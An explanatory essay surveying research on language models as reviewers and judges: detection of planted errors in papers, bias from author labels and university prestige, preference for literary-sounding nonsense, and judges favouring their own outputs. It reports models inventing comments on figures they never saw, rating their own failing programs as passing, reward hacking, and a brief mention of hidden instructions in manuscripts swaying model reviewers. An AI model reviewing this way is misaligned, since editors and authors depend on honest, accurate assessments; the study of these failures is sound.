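Researchers can't run an article like a program, so they plant errors in it instead. Two rates measure a reviewer's performance. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of flawed articles the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound articles the reviewer leaves unflagged. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who flags every article has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

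Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted articles have a serious flaw, and a model judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. It flags 60 of the flawed articles and 180 of the 900 sound ones, so an editor who rejected every flagged article would reject three sound ones for each flawed one. The judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 25%, and it would be lower if fewer articles had flaws.

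### Two hundred articles from leading journals

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. Four models reviewed 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them, so the other two averaged 92.5%. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, suited to its field. The models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

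Hamroun treats the harsh recommendations as a sign of low specificity, since editors had already accepted every article. But published articles can have faults, and a reviewer might reasonably ask for another revision of many of them. Journals also weigh importance, so a referee can want major changes to an article that an editor is right to publish. Since nobody knows how many of the 200 articles were sound, the 75.6% isn't a true false-alarm rate.

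This objection doesn't explain why the models' recommendations differed so much. The models reviewed the same articles, but one recommended major changes to 35 of them and another recommended major changes to all 200, so they can't both have applied the right standard. Even if all 200 needed more work, a recommendation that never varies can't help an editor choose among them.

Comparing reviews of the same article before and after someone adds flaws to it can test a reviewer even if the original was not perfect. The survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which changes that made a paper's argument unsound did not affect the scores or tone of automated reviews significantly more than superficial edits did.

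Other models are far too lenient. In *All accept, no reject* (2026), six OpenAI models decided whether to accept 137 manuscripts from a public collection of papers and reviews. Four of the models accepted more than 98%. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, came close to the human acceptance rate of about 67%, but all six did very poorly at picking the same papers as humans did. A model's acceptance rate can therefore make it look well calibrated even when it accepts the wrong papers.

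### How many planted errors models find

Human reviewers also miss most planted errors. In the controlled trials cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors, and training the reviewers helped little.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors serious enough to invalidate a paper's main claims. They used papers accepted in 2025 by ICML, a machine learning conference, because the models were less likely to have seen such recent papers in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 inserted the errors, and the researchers' software filtered out trivial ones, leaving 713 altered papers. Five models then ranked the passages they judged most likely to contain a serious error.

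GPT-5 did best. The planted error was among the first three passages it listed in 19.2% of papers and among the first ten in 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted 448 of the 713 errors but came last, at 19.8% for ten passages, so being able to write subtle errors evidently doesn't make a model good at finding them.

Results also depend on whether the prompt asks for errors at all. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah with 13 flawed papers, in which GPT-4 missed flaws when asked to "review the paper" and did better when asked specifically to find errors. Alharbi (2026) tested this more systematically in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, using submissions to the ICLR conference and two older models that can read both text and images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts and left the contradictory evidence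 in place so that each error was detectable. For example, a paper's abstract might give a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still reported 2.25.

The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when told to check the abstract against the results and the text against the figures. The reviews also gave little sign of which papers were good. When the models read only the text, they gave every group of manuscripts an average score between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10, including the groups that human reviewers had scored 3.4 and 6.8 on average.

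Showing the models the figures raised their scores and lowered the share of errors they found. When they had no figures, half of their reviews described figures anyway. This is what one would expect if a model was continuing a typical review, which often comments on figures, rather than describing what it had read.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests two models specially trained to review machine learning papers. They found 1.7% and 2.8% of the errors planted in papers from that field. They may have learned to write like reviewers without learning to check the papers. General-purpose models did much better. In one of the audit's two test fields, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% of the errors and GPT-5.5 found 60% when given a free-form prompt. A more structured prompt raised Claude's figure to 53% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work through a task in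 many steps, found 73% in one of the fields.

The range was similar for psychology papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten papers. The best of several models and commercial reviewing tools caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have improved its score just by raising more complaints.

The highest figure comes from medicine. Гоменюк (2026), in the Russian news report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, says that models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%. The report appears to describe an experiment by Brian and colleagues, who planted errors in clinical trials. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the biologist Heng Li accepts that models are good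 at spotting errors, but says this experiment has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences, where authors must answer every comment. A reviewer who finds every planted error can still obscure the main scientific problem with thirty minor points.

### Which errors they miss

An average detection rate hides large differences between kinds of error. In Alharbi's test, Pixtral-Large found about two thirds of the impossible statistical claims, such as a difference described as significant with a p-value of 0.08. A reader who knows that significance usually requires a value below 0.05 can spot this mistake within a single sentence. Conflicting numbers in different parts of a paper were harder to find. Pixtral-Large found 36% when it read only the text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B found 1%. Neither model found any errors that reversed the direction of a trend.

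Missing information is hard to notice for a different reason. A deletion leaves no odd sentence to spot, so the reviewer has to know what a complete paper would have contained. All the systems in Litvak's test together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested whether review systems find important errors more often than trivial ones. A model mapped the claims and evidence in each of 257 conference papers as a network, and Teo and colleagues used these maps to plant 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim. The systems detected fewer contradictions the further these were from a main claim. That is reassuring, because a distant contradiction usually matters less. However, authors also tend to repeat their main claims, which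 gives a reviewer more chances to notice a conflict.

Some planted errors may also be too easy to spot. When human raters examined 50 of these contradictions, they found that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them. A model might flag such a passage because it is unexpected, without checking the argument. The test would then partly measure familiarity again, even though its answer key doesn't depend on taste. Authors' own mistakes usually fit the surrounding text, because the authors believed what they were writing.

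The grading is another weakness. Reading thousands of reviews to see whether each one mentions the planted error takes too long, so Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3. It was right 99.9% of the time on unaltered papers, and it recognised 86.8% of the reviews that had correctly identified a contradiction. Because o3 missed some successes but gave almost no undeserved credit, the systems' true detection rates were probably somewhat higher than reported. Alharbi's grader was Pixtral-Large, which had also proposed the errors and written half the reviews. A person checked 63 of its decisions and agreed with 92% of them.

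### Errors that authors really made

Researchers can avoid artificial errors by using papers that their authors have withdrawn. arXiv keeps a public record of such papers, often with a note giving the reason. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* uses them to test models as quality checkers, which look for serious problems instead of writing full reviews. Xi and colleagues point out that the notes often don't identify the exact error. Many of the papers also never went through peer review, so they may contain other mistakes, and a model that correctly reports one of those will be marked as raising a false alarm.

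The SPOT benchmark deals with the vague notes by using 91 errors in 83 papers that the papers' authors had confirmed. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, no model tested in 2025 found more than 21.1% of them, and no model's precision exceeded 6.1%. At that precision, about one complaint in 16 matched a confirmed error. Some of the other 15 may have been real errors that nobody had confirmed, so the true precision may have been higher, but an editor would still have had to check all 16.

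The models may also have been trained on withdrawn papers and the notes explaining the withdrawals, which would make real errors easier to find than in a new submission. Planted errors in recent papers largely avoid this problem, and hand-checked real errors avoid the unnatural wording that planted ones can have, so the two kinds of test partly offset each other's weaknesses.

Some errors don't appear in the article. An author might run an analysis twenty times and report only the best result, in a paper with no internal contradiction. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on research done by AI systems, in which half of the cases had a hidden methodological failure. Auditing from the manuscript alone was 53.7% accurate, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose to 81.5% with records of how the system had done the work. A more capable reader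 might not have done much better from the manuscript alone, because the evidence was missing from it.

### Qualities without an answer key

An experimenter can make an article wrong by changing a sentence, but can't make it important that way. Originality can be tested to a limited extent by planting a claim copied from an earlier paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a benchmark of ten systems for scoring novelty, in which the systems caught copied or paraphrased claims more reliably than claims whose parts were spread over several earlier papers. Catching both kinds would show only that a system can recognise old ideas, not that it can tell a valuable new idea from a pointless one.

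The same limit applies to fiction. An editor could change a character's eyes from brown to blue halfway through a manuscript and see whether a model reports the change. This would be a fair test of careful reading, and a model that failed it would be a poor choice for screening submissions. But passing it wouldn't show that the model can judge a novel's quality, because a dull novel can also be consistent.

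## Experiments that change the label or the wording

Kousha and Thelwall compared existing articles, so they couldn't tell whether complex wording caused ChatGPT's higher scores. An experiment can test this by giving a judge two versions of a text with the same content but different wording. Researchers can also give the judge the same text twice and change only the information that comes with it, such as the author's name. In both designs, if the average score changes, the researcher's change must have caused it.

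An experiment that changes only the label can measure the label's effect even if nobody knows how good the text is. The text's quality is the same in both cases, so subtracting one average score from the other leaves only that effect.

A label effect can be reasonable. For example, someone with no time to finish a book may take into account who wrote it. The effect is harder to defend when the judge has the whole text or when the question has nothing to do with the author.

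Changing the wording is less exact for literature, because wording is part of what makes a poem or story good. The researcher has to make a change that no sensible reader would call an improvement.

### Human and machine authors

In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one dull story in 99 styles. A passenger boards a bus, argues with another passenger, and later gets fashion advice from a friend. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and one in Cockney dialect. They had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models compared Queneau's passage with GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the style.

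A third of the people saw no labels. Another third saw true labels, which credited one passage to Queneau and his translator and the other to GPT-4. The rest saw the same labels swapped. The models judged the passages under all three conditions. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by each of the 14. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine-written passage.

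| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's passages | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, passages by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

People and models both favoured whichever passage had the human label, and the effect was larger in each of the 13 models than in people. The human label in the original test was "Queneau", a famous name, so his fame might have contributed to the effect. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The effect was about as large both times, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

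The Bradley–Terry formula gives an idea of how much the label is worth. For the 13 models, moving the human label from Queneau's passage to GPT-4's raised GPT-4's lead in strength by 1.44, which means that the label adds about 0.72 to whichever passage has it. Between two equally good passages, the one labelled human would win 67% of the time. A passage good enough to win 88% of unlabelled comparisons would still win 78% if its rival had the human label. The models found Queneau and GPT-4 almost equal without labels, and close contests of this kind are where a label can change the most verdicts. (The calculation treats the label's effect as the same for every style, which it wasn't.)

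One of the 30 styles, the lipogram, has a right answer because the text must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation never uses it, while GPT-4's version contains it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's failed lipogram in 11 of 38 runs with true labels and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human. One of them, GPT-4o mini, praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose the failed version less often when the labels were swapped (6 of 33) than when they were true (12 of 31). The numbers are small, but on this style the swapped labels made the models less accurate.

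For the Cockney passages, the models picked GPT-4's version 9 out of 39 times with true labels and 35 out of 39 times with swapped ones. Their explanations also changed with the labels. With Wright's passage labeled as human, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that its heavy phonetic spelling showed a "deep commitment" to the accent, while Claude Sonnet 4 called the same spelling "nearly incomprehensible" when the label was AI.

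Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations from the second experiment, in which one model had discussed the same two passages under opposite labels. The model's choice changed in 32.5% of the pairs. The net shift towards the passage labelled human was 25.8 points, so about nine in ten of the changes must have gone in that direction. When a model discussed obedience to a formal rule both times, its argument switched sides in 30% of cases, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity. Language models coded the arguments, with a majority of three deciding each case. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, as justifications, so the explanations don't reveal how the models chose. But they do show that an editor can't detect a label effect by checking whether a model's reasons sound sensible.

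The task was to match a style, which is narrower than judging whether a passage is good, and all the human-written passages came from one unusual book. A second study suggests the effect isn't limited to literature. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people and models how much they trusted pieces of information. Both trusted the same content more when it was labeled human than when it was labeled AI. Eye-tracking showed that people relied heavily on the label. Sun and colleagues also measured the models' attention, the part of the computation that weights the different words of a prompt. Relative to its length, the label received more attention than the content, especially when the label was human.

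The swapped labels are stronger evidence than high attention, because a word can receive high attention without changing the answer. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, people also seem to have used the labels as a shortcut, since they took about 90 seconds to do the task with labels and 116 seconds without them.

### Names and universities on research articles

In a classic experiment of this kind, researchers send employers matched résumés under different names and count the replies. They can't send the same résumé to the same employer twice without giving the experiment away, so they need many résumés, which differ in other ways too. A language model that keeps no memory between requests can review the same paper hundreds of times under different names.

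Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, varied the author's university on 252 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Nine models rated each paper with an invented author from one of eight highly ranked universities or one of eight lower-ranked ones. All nine favoured the highly ranked group, though most comparisons ended in a tie. On the accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the version from the higher-ranked university higher in 25.2% of comparisons and the version from the lower-ranked one higher in 7.4%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%.

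The ties partly result from rounding. Suppose a model gives a rating of 6 a probability of 60% and a rating of 7 a probability of 40%. It will print a 6, but its average rating is 6.4. If a better-known university raises the probability of a 7 to 45%, the average rises to 6.45, but the model still prints a 6. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared these averages for Ministral 8B, the stronger university won 68.6% of comparisons on accepted papers and lost 26.6%, compared with 4.3% and 1.5% when they used the printed ratings.

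Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias and suggest that later training may have masked it. The percentages don't show how large the bias is, because a difference of 0.01 on a ten-point scale counts as a win. Even a tiny bias could matter in practice, though, because Thelwall and Yang recommend this kind of averaging to separate articles with tied scores, where a tiny advantage for one university decides the order.

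Some of the effects were large enough to change a recommendation. QwQ-32B, another of the nine models, rated 21.4% of the rejected papers above the acceptance line when the author came from a stronger university and 17.5% when the author came from a weaker one. It rated 3.2% of the accepted papers below the line with the stronger university and 7.9% with the weaker one. The author's publication record made a bigger difference. An author with 100 papers at leading venues got a higher rating than one with none in at least 20% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, and the reverse was rare. Professors also got higher ratings than undergraduates. The results for men's and women's names were mixed, with some models favouring women.

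Some of the written reviews openly mentioned the university. Gemini wrote that one paper's affiliation, the University of Lagos, "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". Another review read "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign" (Carnegie Mellon University is a leading centre for computer science).

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested only one model, GPT-4o mini, but in more fields. It attributed ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states, and collected 402,500 responses. Articles attributed to the less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in the physical, biological and social sciences. The effects on recommendations to reject were smaller, and most were not statistically significant after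 correction for the number of comparisons. One that remained significant was a penalty for women at the less prestigious universities.

The model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when any name and university were included than when the author line was missing, a drop of about a quarter from the average rate. The many responses make such estimates precise for these ten articles, but ten articles are a small sample of published research.

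Removing the author line doesn't guarantee a blind review. Before the experiment, GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles. The journal had published the articles after the model's training data ended, but drafts and press coverage had been online earlier. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify any author.

### One sentence added to a novel

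A judge that has read a whole novel needs hints about its author much less. Church, who proposed the online bookshop that would rank books by their text, tested whether models ignore such hints. According to *When Evaluating Literary Fiction, Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*, changing one word in a prompt can move the grade for a short piece by 20 to 60 points out of 100. The word determines whether the publisher has published or rejected the author 14 times.

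Church then tried a similar change on *Farisa's Crossing*, Church's own 450,000-word novel. The judge was Gemini 3, which can take in a text of that length at once. The scale ran from 0 (slush pile) to 100 (a classic), with 40 for commercial fiction and 80 for an award winner. The first prompt presented the book as someone else's manuscript and gave no history, and Gemini 3 graded it 87. The second prompt added, in a 13-word sentence, that the publisher had rejected the author's other work 14 times, and the grade fell to 35.

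Suppose the judge's grade is a weighted average of the grade the prompt leads it to expect and its impression of the text. The text is the same in both runs, so only the expected grade can change. Even if the added sentence lowered the expected grade from 100 to 0, the expected grade would need a weight of 52% to produce a drop of 52 points, which is slightly more than the weight left for the judge's impression of the novel.

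The experiment used only one novel, which Church wrote. Church reports a single grade for each prompt, so some of the 52-point difference could be variation between runs. Church doesn't fully trust the 87 either, and thinks the novel might deserve 65. In both runs, Gemini 3 gave articulate reasons for its grade and identified some real weaknesses, so a reader couldn't tell from its comments that the grade was unreliable. Church found Claude models the most resistant to this kind of prompt, though still unreliable.

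Church offers three explanations. Text near the start of a prompt may have too much influence on what follows. Models may imitate human prejudice, since an agent who knew of 14 rejections might not open the manuscript. Or models may take the sentence about rejections as a sign that the user wants reasons to reject the book, and supply them. Moving the sentence to the end of the prompt would test the first explanation, and attributing the rejections to a rival publisher would test the third.

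Church's bookshop could avoid the problem in its own prompts by including only the text. But authors would still control that text, which could include a preface full of praise for the writer.

### Nonsense with a literary sound

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, changed the wording instead of the label. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes his tests of OpenAI's models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made many versions by adding words from categories such as references to the body, film noir atmosphere, and technical jargon. The models rated each version out of 10 for literary quality, and Heilig repeated the tests many times.

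The most extreme versions made almost no sense. One included the words "corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". The models rated it highly, and they consistently preferred such nonsense to plainer text, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

The plain version is not outstanding, so a reader might reasonably give a strange but meaningful alternative a higher score. A higher score becomes harder to justify as the alternatives lose their meaning. These tests give much better evidence than Kousha and Thelwall's abstracts that the vocabulary itself raises the score, because Heilig chose the words and there was no good research behind them.

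Heilig attributes this taste to training with model judges. If a developer rewards a model for text that other models rate highly, the model may learn to write what those judges prefer and later apply the same standard when it judges. He told the news agency AFP that such effects could pass through several generations of models, and he found this one in successive versions of GPT-5. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) offers some support for this mechanism. It describes training a model on creative writing against an automated preference judge, and its list of faults needing a penalty included "circular pseudo-profound dialogue", meaning lines that sound dramatic but contradict each other.

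But persistence across versions doesn't identify the cause, because related models also share training texts and human ratings. The taste is also older than GPT-5. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) found that models rated sentences such as "The secret of the universe comprehends spiritual creativity" too highly on a five-point scale from research on people. These sentences string together impressive words without a meaning. Training with model judges may have strengthened the taste, but something else could have started it.

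After Heilig published an earlier round of tests in August 2025, GPT began to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. If so, a good result on the old phrases would no longer show that GPT had stopped favouring nonsense, and each new test would need new phrases.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the research, agreed that the effect could bypass a model's judgment. He said people might exploit it, for example, at journals that use models to review submissions. But he doubted that humans are very different, since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots. Testing this would require people to rate the same sentences, and The Star mentions no such comparison.

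### Which of these biases people share

Human reviewers also favour prestigious universities. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which authors from top-ranked institutions had a lower acceptance rate when reviewers didn't know who they were. The evidence on gender is mixed for human reviewers, as it is for models. An analysis of 145 journals found no systematic disadvantage for women in reviewers' ratings or editors' decisions, though other studies have found differences in some settings.

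A model could have learned to favor prestigious universities from the large amount of human writing about universities in its training corpus. Howell and colleagues tested for this association outside peer review by having a model write CVs for the same invented authors. The CVs exaggerated real differences between prestigious and less prestigious universities and in places reversed them. The association therefore isn't limited to reviewing, though it is partly wrong. Prestige also has a more consistent effect than gender or race. Howell and colleagues suggest this is because developers have trained models to avoid treating people differently by gender and race, but apparently not by university.

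Like models, people prefer text labelled human, so the models' preference likely comes from human writing or human ratings. Haverals and Martin think both contributed. In the training corpus, mentions of AI writing often come with criticism, and preference training rewards a model for deferring to people. Their experiments can't separate the two influences because the models they tested had already had both kinds of training. Giving the same passages to one model before and after preference training would help separate them.

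A human origin doesn't explain why the preference was 2.5 times as large in models as in people. It explains the lipogram result even less well, because the human label made people stricter and models more lenient. Nobody has yet run Church's test on two groups of editors, giving them the same long novel with and without the sentence about rejections. Researchers have also documented hidden instructions in manuscripts that swayed model reviewers, whereas a person who noticed such an instruction would have no reason to obey it.

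## Experiments on whether judges favour their own writing

In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the models could see from labels which passage a machine had supposedly written. A judge might also favour its own text without any label, because of how the text reads. This self-preference is hard to measure, because choosing its own text shows bias only if the rival text is equally good. If a strong model chooses its own answer over a weak model's 90% of the time, its answer may be the better one in all of those cases.

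### Allowing for quality

One way to correct for quality is to subtract an outside verdict. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use this measure:

self-preference = how often the judge chooses its own text − how often outside judges choose that text

Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, two models of similar size, answered the same 500 requests. Each model then compared the two sets of answers, as did three outside judges, which were models from other companies. Qwen chose its own answer in 52.3% of pairs, but the outside judges chose it in 54.5%, so Qwen's self-preference was −2.2 points. Llama chose its own answer in half the pairs, but the outside judges chose it in only 45.5%. Llama therefore overrated itself, with a self-preference of 4.5 points, even though it chose its own answers less often than Qwen chose its own.

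With 500 pairs, a gap of two points could easily be chance. The outside judges are also language models, and in a check on 100 pairs they agreed with people on 74%.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used people's votes instead. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For each judge, they measured how often it agreed with people who had preferred its own reply, and subtracted how often it agreed with people who had preferred the other one. The counts for GPT-4 were:

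| People preferred | GPT-4 chose its own reply | GPT-4 chose the other reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's reply | 1,852 | 108 |
| The other reply | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the human votes for its own replies and 42.4% of the votes against them. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. Chen and colleagues' formula gives a difference of only 2.3 points from the same counts, because GPT-4 chose its own reply in 89.9% of the pairs and people chose it in 87.6%.

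Mistakes in people's votes can inflate the larger figure. If GPT-4's reply is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the worse reply one time in ten, they will vote for the other reply 140 times, 95 of them by mistake. A judge that always picks the better reply will agree with 45 of those 140 votes (32%) and with 855 of the 860 votes for GPT-4 (99%). The difference gives this unbiased judge a score of 0.67 on the measure.

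Researchers can also match the texts for quality before the judge sees them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 requests. They kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten, and counted a judge's choice only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of its pairs. In pairs between two other models, it chose a given answer 43.4% of the time, so its self-preference was 30.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rates were 19.3% and 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others', and three showed little preference either way.

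These results make it unlikely that every model favours itself. But the measure depends on GPT-5 and Gemini having matched the answers well, and it doesn't include how other judges rated the same answers. If Claude's answers lacked something that most other judges like, those judges would also choose them less often, and Claude's low figure would have nothing to do with who wrote them.

### Recognition or predictability

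Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that a judge can favour its own text without a label because it recognises its own writing. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, identify their own summaries and rate them. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own summaries.

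The study changed models' ability to recognise their own text and found that their preference for it changed too, which is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation between the two. But the training may have changed other things about the models, and Wataoka and colleagues object that the study didn't compare the models' preferences with people's.

Judges may favour their own writing for a simpler reason, which doesn't require them to recognise it. A model builds its text from words to which it gives high probabilities, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. If judges favour all text with low perplexity, they will favour their own.

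To test this, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by the difference in their perplexity to the judge. Four of the six models they tested preferred the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own reply from those that didn't. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges chose the more predictable reply about equally often in both groups, so authorship seemed to add little to this preference.

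The test left out GPT-4, the model with the highest measured self-preference, because its perplexities were not available. Wataoka and colleagues later found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 also favoured predictable text, but the Chatbot Arena data contained no human votes on those models' replies. The researchers therefore couldn't check whether predictability explained self-preference in the stronger models.

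Rewriting the texts removes some of the clues to who wrote them. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same attractive or humorous style. With the attractive style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. This suggests that style accounts for much of the preference, but we can't tell from it which of the two explanations is right, because rewriting an answer both makes it harder to recognise and changes its perplexity.

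### The same mistake by another model

When questions have known answers, researchers can select pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right. Every vote for its own answer is then a mistake. But a judge that couldn't answer the question may also be unable to tell which answer is right, in which case it would make some of these mistakes by guessing.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for such guessing:

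1. Find the questions that the judge answered wrongly and a rival model answered correctly.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it gives to its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and record the probability that the judge gives to that one.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.

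The questions are equally hard for the judge in both comparisons, but only one comparison includes the judge's own text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

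Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier lines of research, including Panickssery and colleagues' work on news summaries. For requests without a right answer, they used verdicts from other language models to decide which answer was worse. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. In about half of the experiments, the remaining self-preference was no longer statistically significant.

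The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, some of them over 100%, so it doesn't mean that only a tenth of each judge's preference is real. On MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B's self-preference fell from 18.7% to −12.6 points, a reduction of 167%, because it favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 65.4% to 23.3 points, a reduction of 64%. The average reduction for these two judges is 116%, even though Llama 3.3 70B still has a large self-preference.

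The control is fair only if the replacement answers are about as bad as the judge's own. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar results. The match is less certain for the news summaries. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own, by 18 to 23 points. GPT-4's replacements came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so they may have been better than GPT-4's own summaries even when they were worse than the summaries they were compared with.

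The control also removes any general preference the judge has for machine-written text. If a judge favoured all such text equally, it would favour the replacement as much as its own, and the subtraction would leave zero. Leaving out replacements from the judge's own family made little difference, but models from different families learn from much of the same text. Roytburg and colleagues therefore test whether a judge favours itself over other models, and a result of zero doesn't show that it treats familiar and unfamiliar writing alike.

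### Larger judges

Chen and colleagues found that larger models had much less self-preference. The researchers compared answers by Qwen2.5 models of several sizes with answers by Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a self-preference of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter model had 2.1. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend larger models as judges.

Roytburg and colleagues used the same collection of answers and found the opposite trend. The table shows the average probability that each Qwen model gave to an inferior answer when the rival answer came from Llama 3.1 70B. The middle column is the first column minus the difference Roytburg and colleagues report.

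| Judge | Its own inferior answer | Another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model chose almost at random, whoever had written the answer. This probably explains Chen and colleagues' figure of 41.7. If the outside judges chose the tiny model's answers only 8% of the time, a judge choosing at random would choose them 42 percentage points more often than they did. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but a greater share of those mistakes favoured their own text.

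For an editor, the 32B model is still the better judge, because it chose its own inferior answer less than half as often as the smallest model did. But size does not reliably predict self-preference outside this family. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference.

### Judging against a checklist

A rubric is a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. Deciding whether a text meets each criterion should leave a judge less room for taste than deciding which text is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether using a rubric also removes self-preference. In one experiment, 12 models wrote programs for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and then judged one another's programs. For each unit test, the judge predicted whether the program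 would pass. Running the programs gave the correct answers.

Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge marked a test as passed when the program had failed it. They divided the judge's rate for its own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of them (38.0%) as passed. Its average rate for programs from unrelated models was 1.9%, which gives a ratio of about 20.

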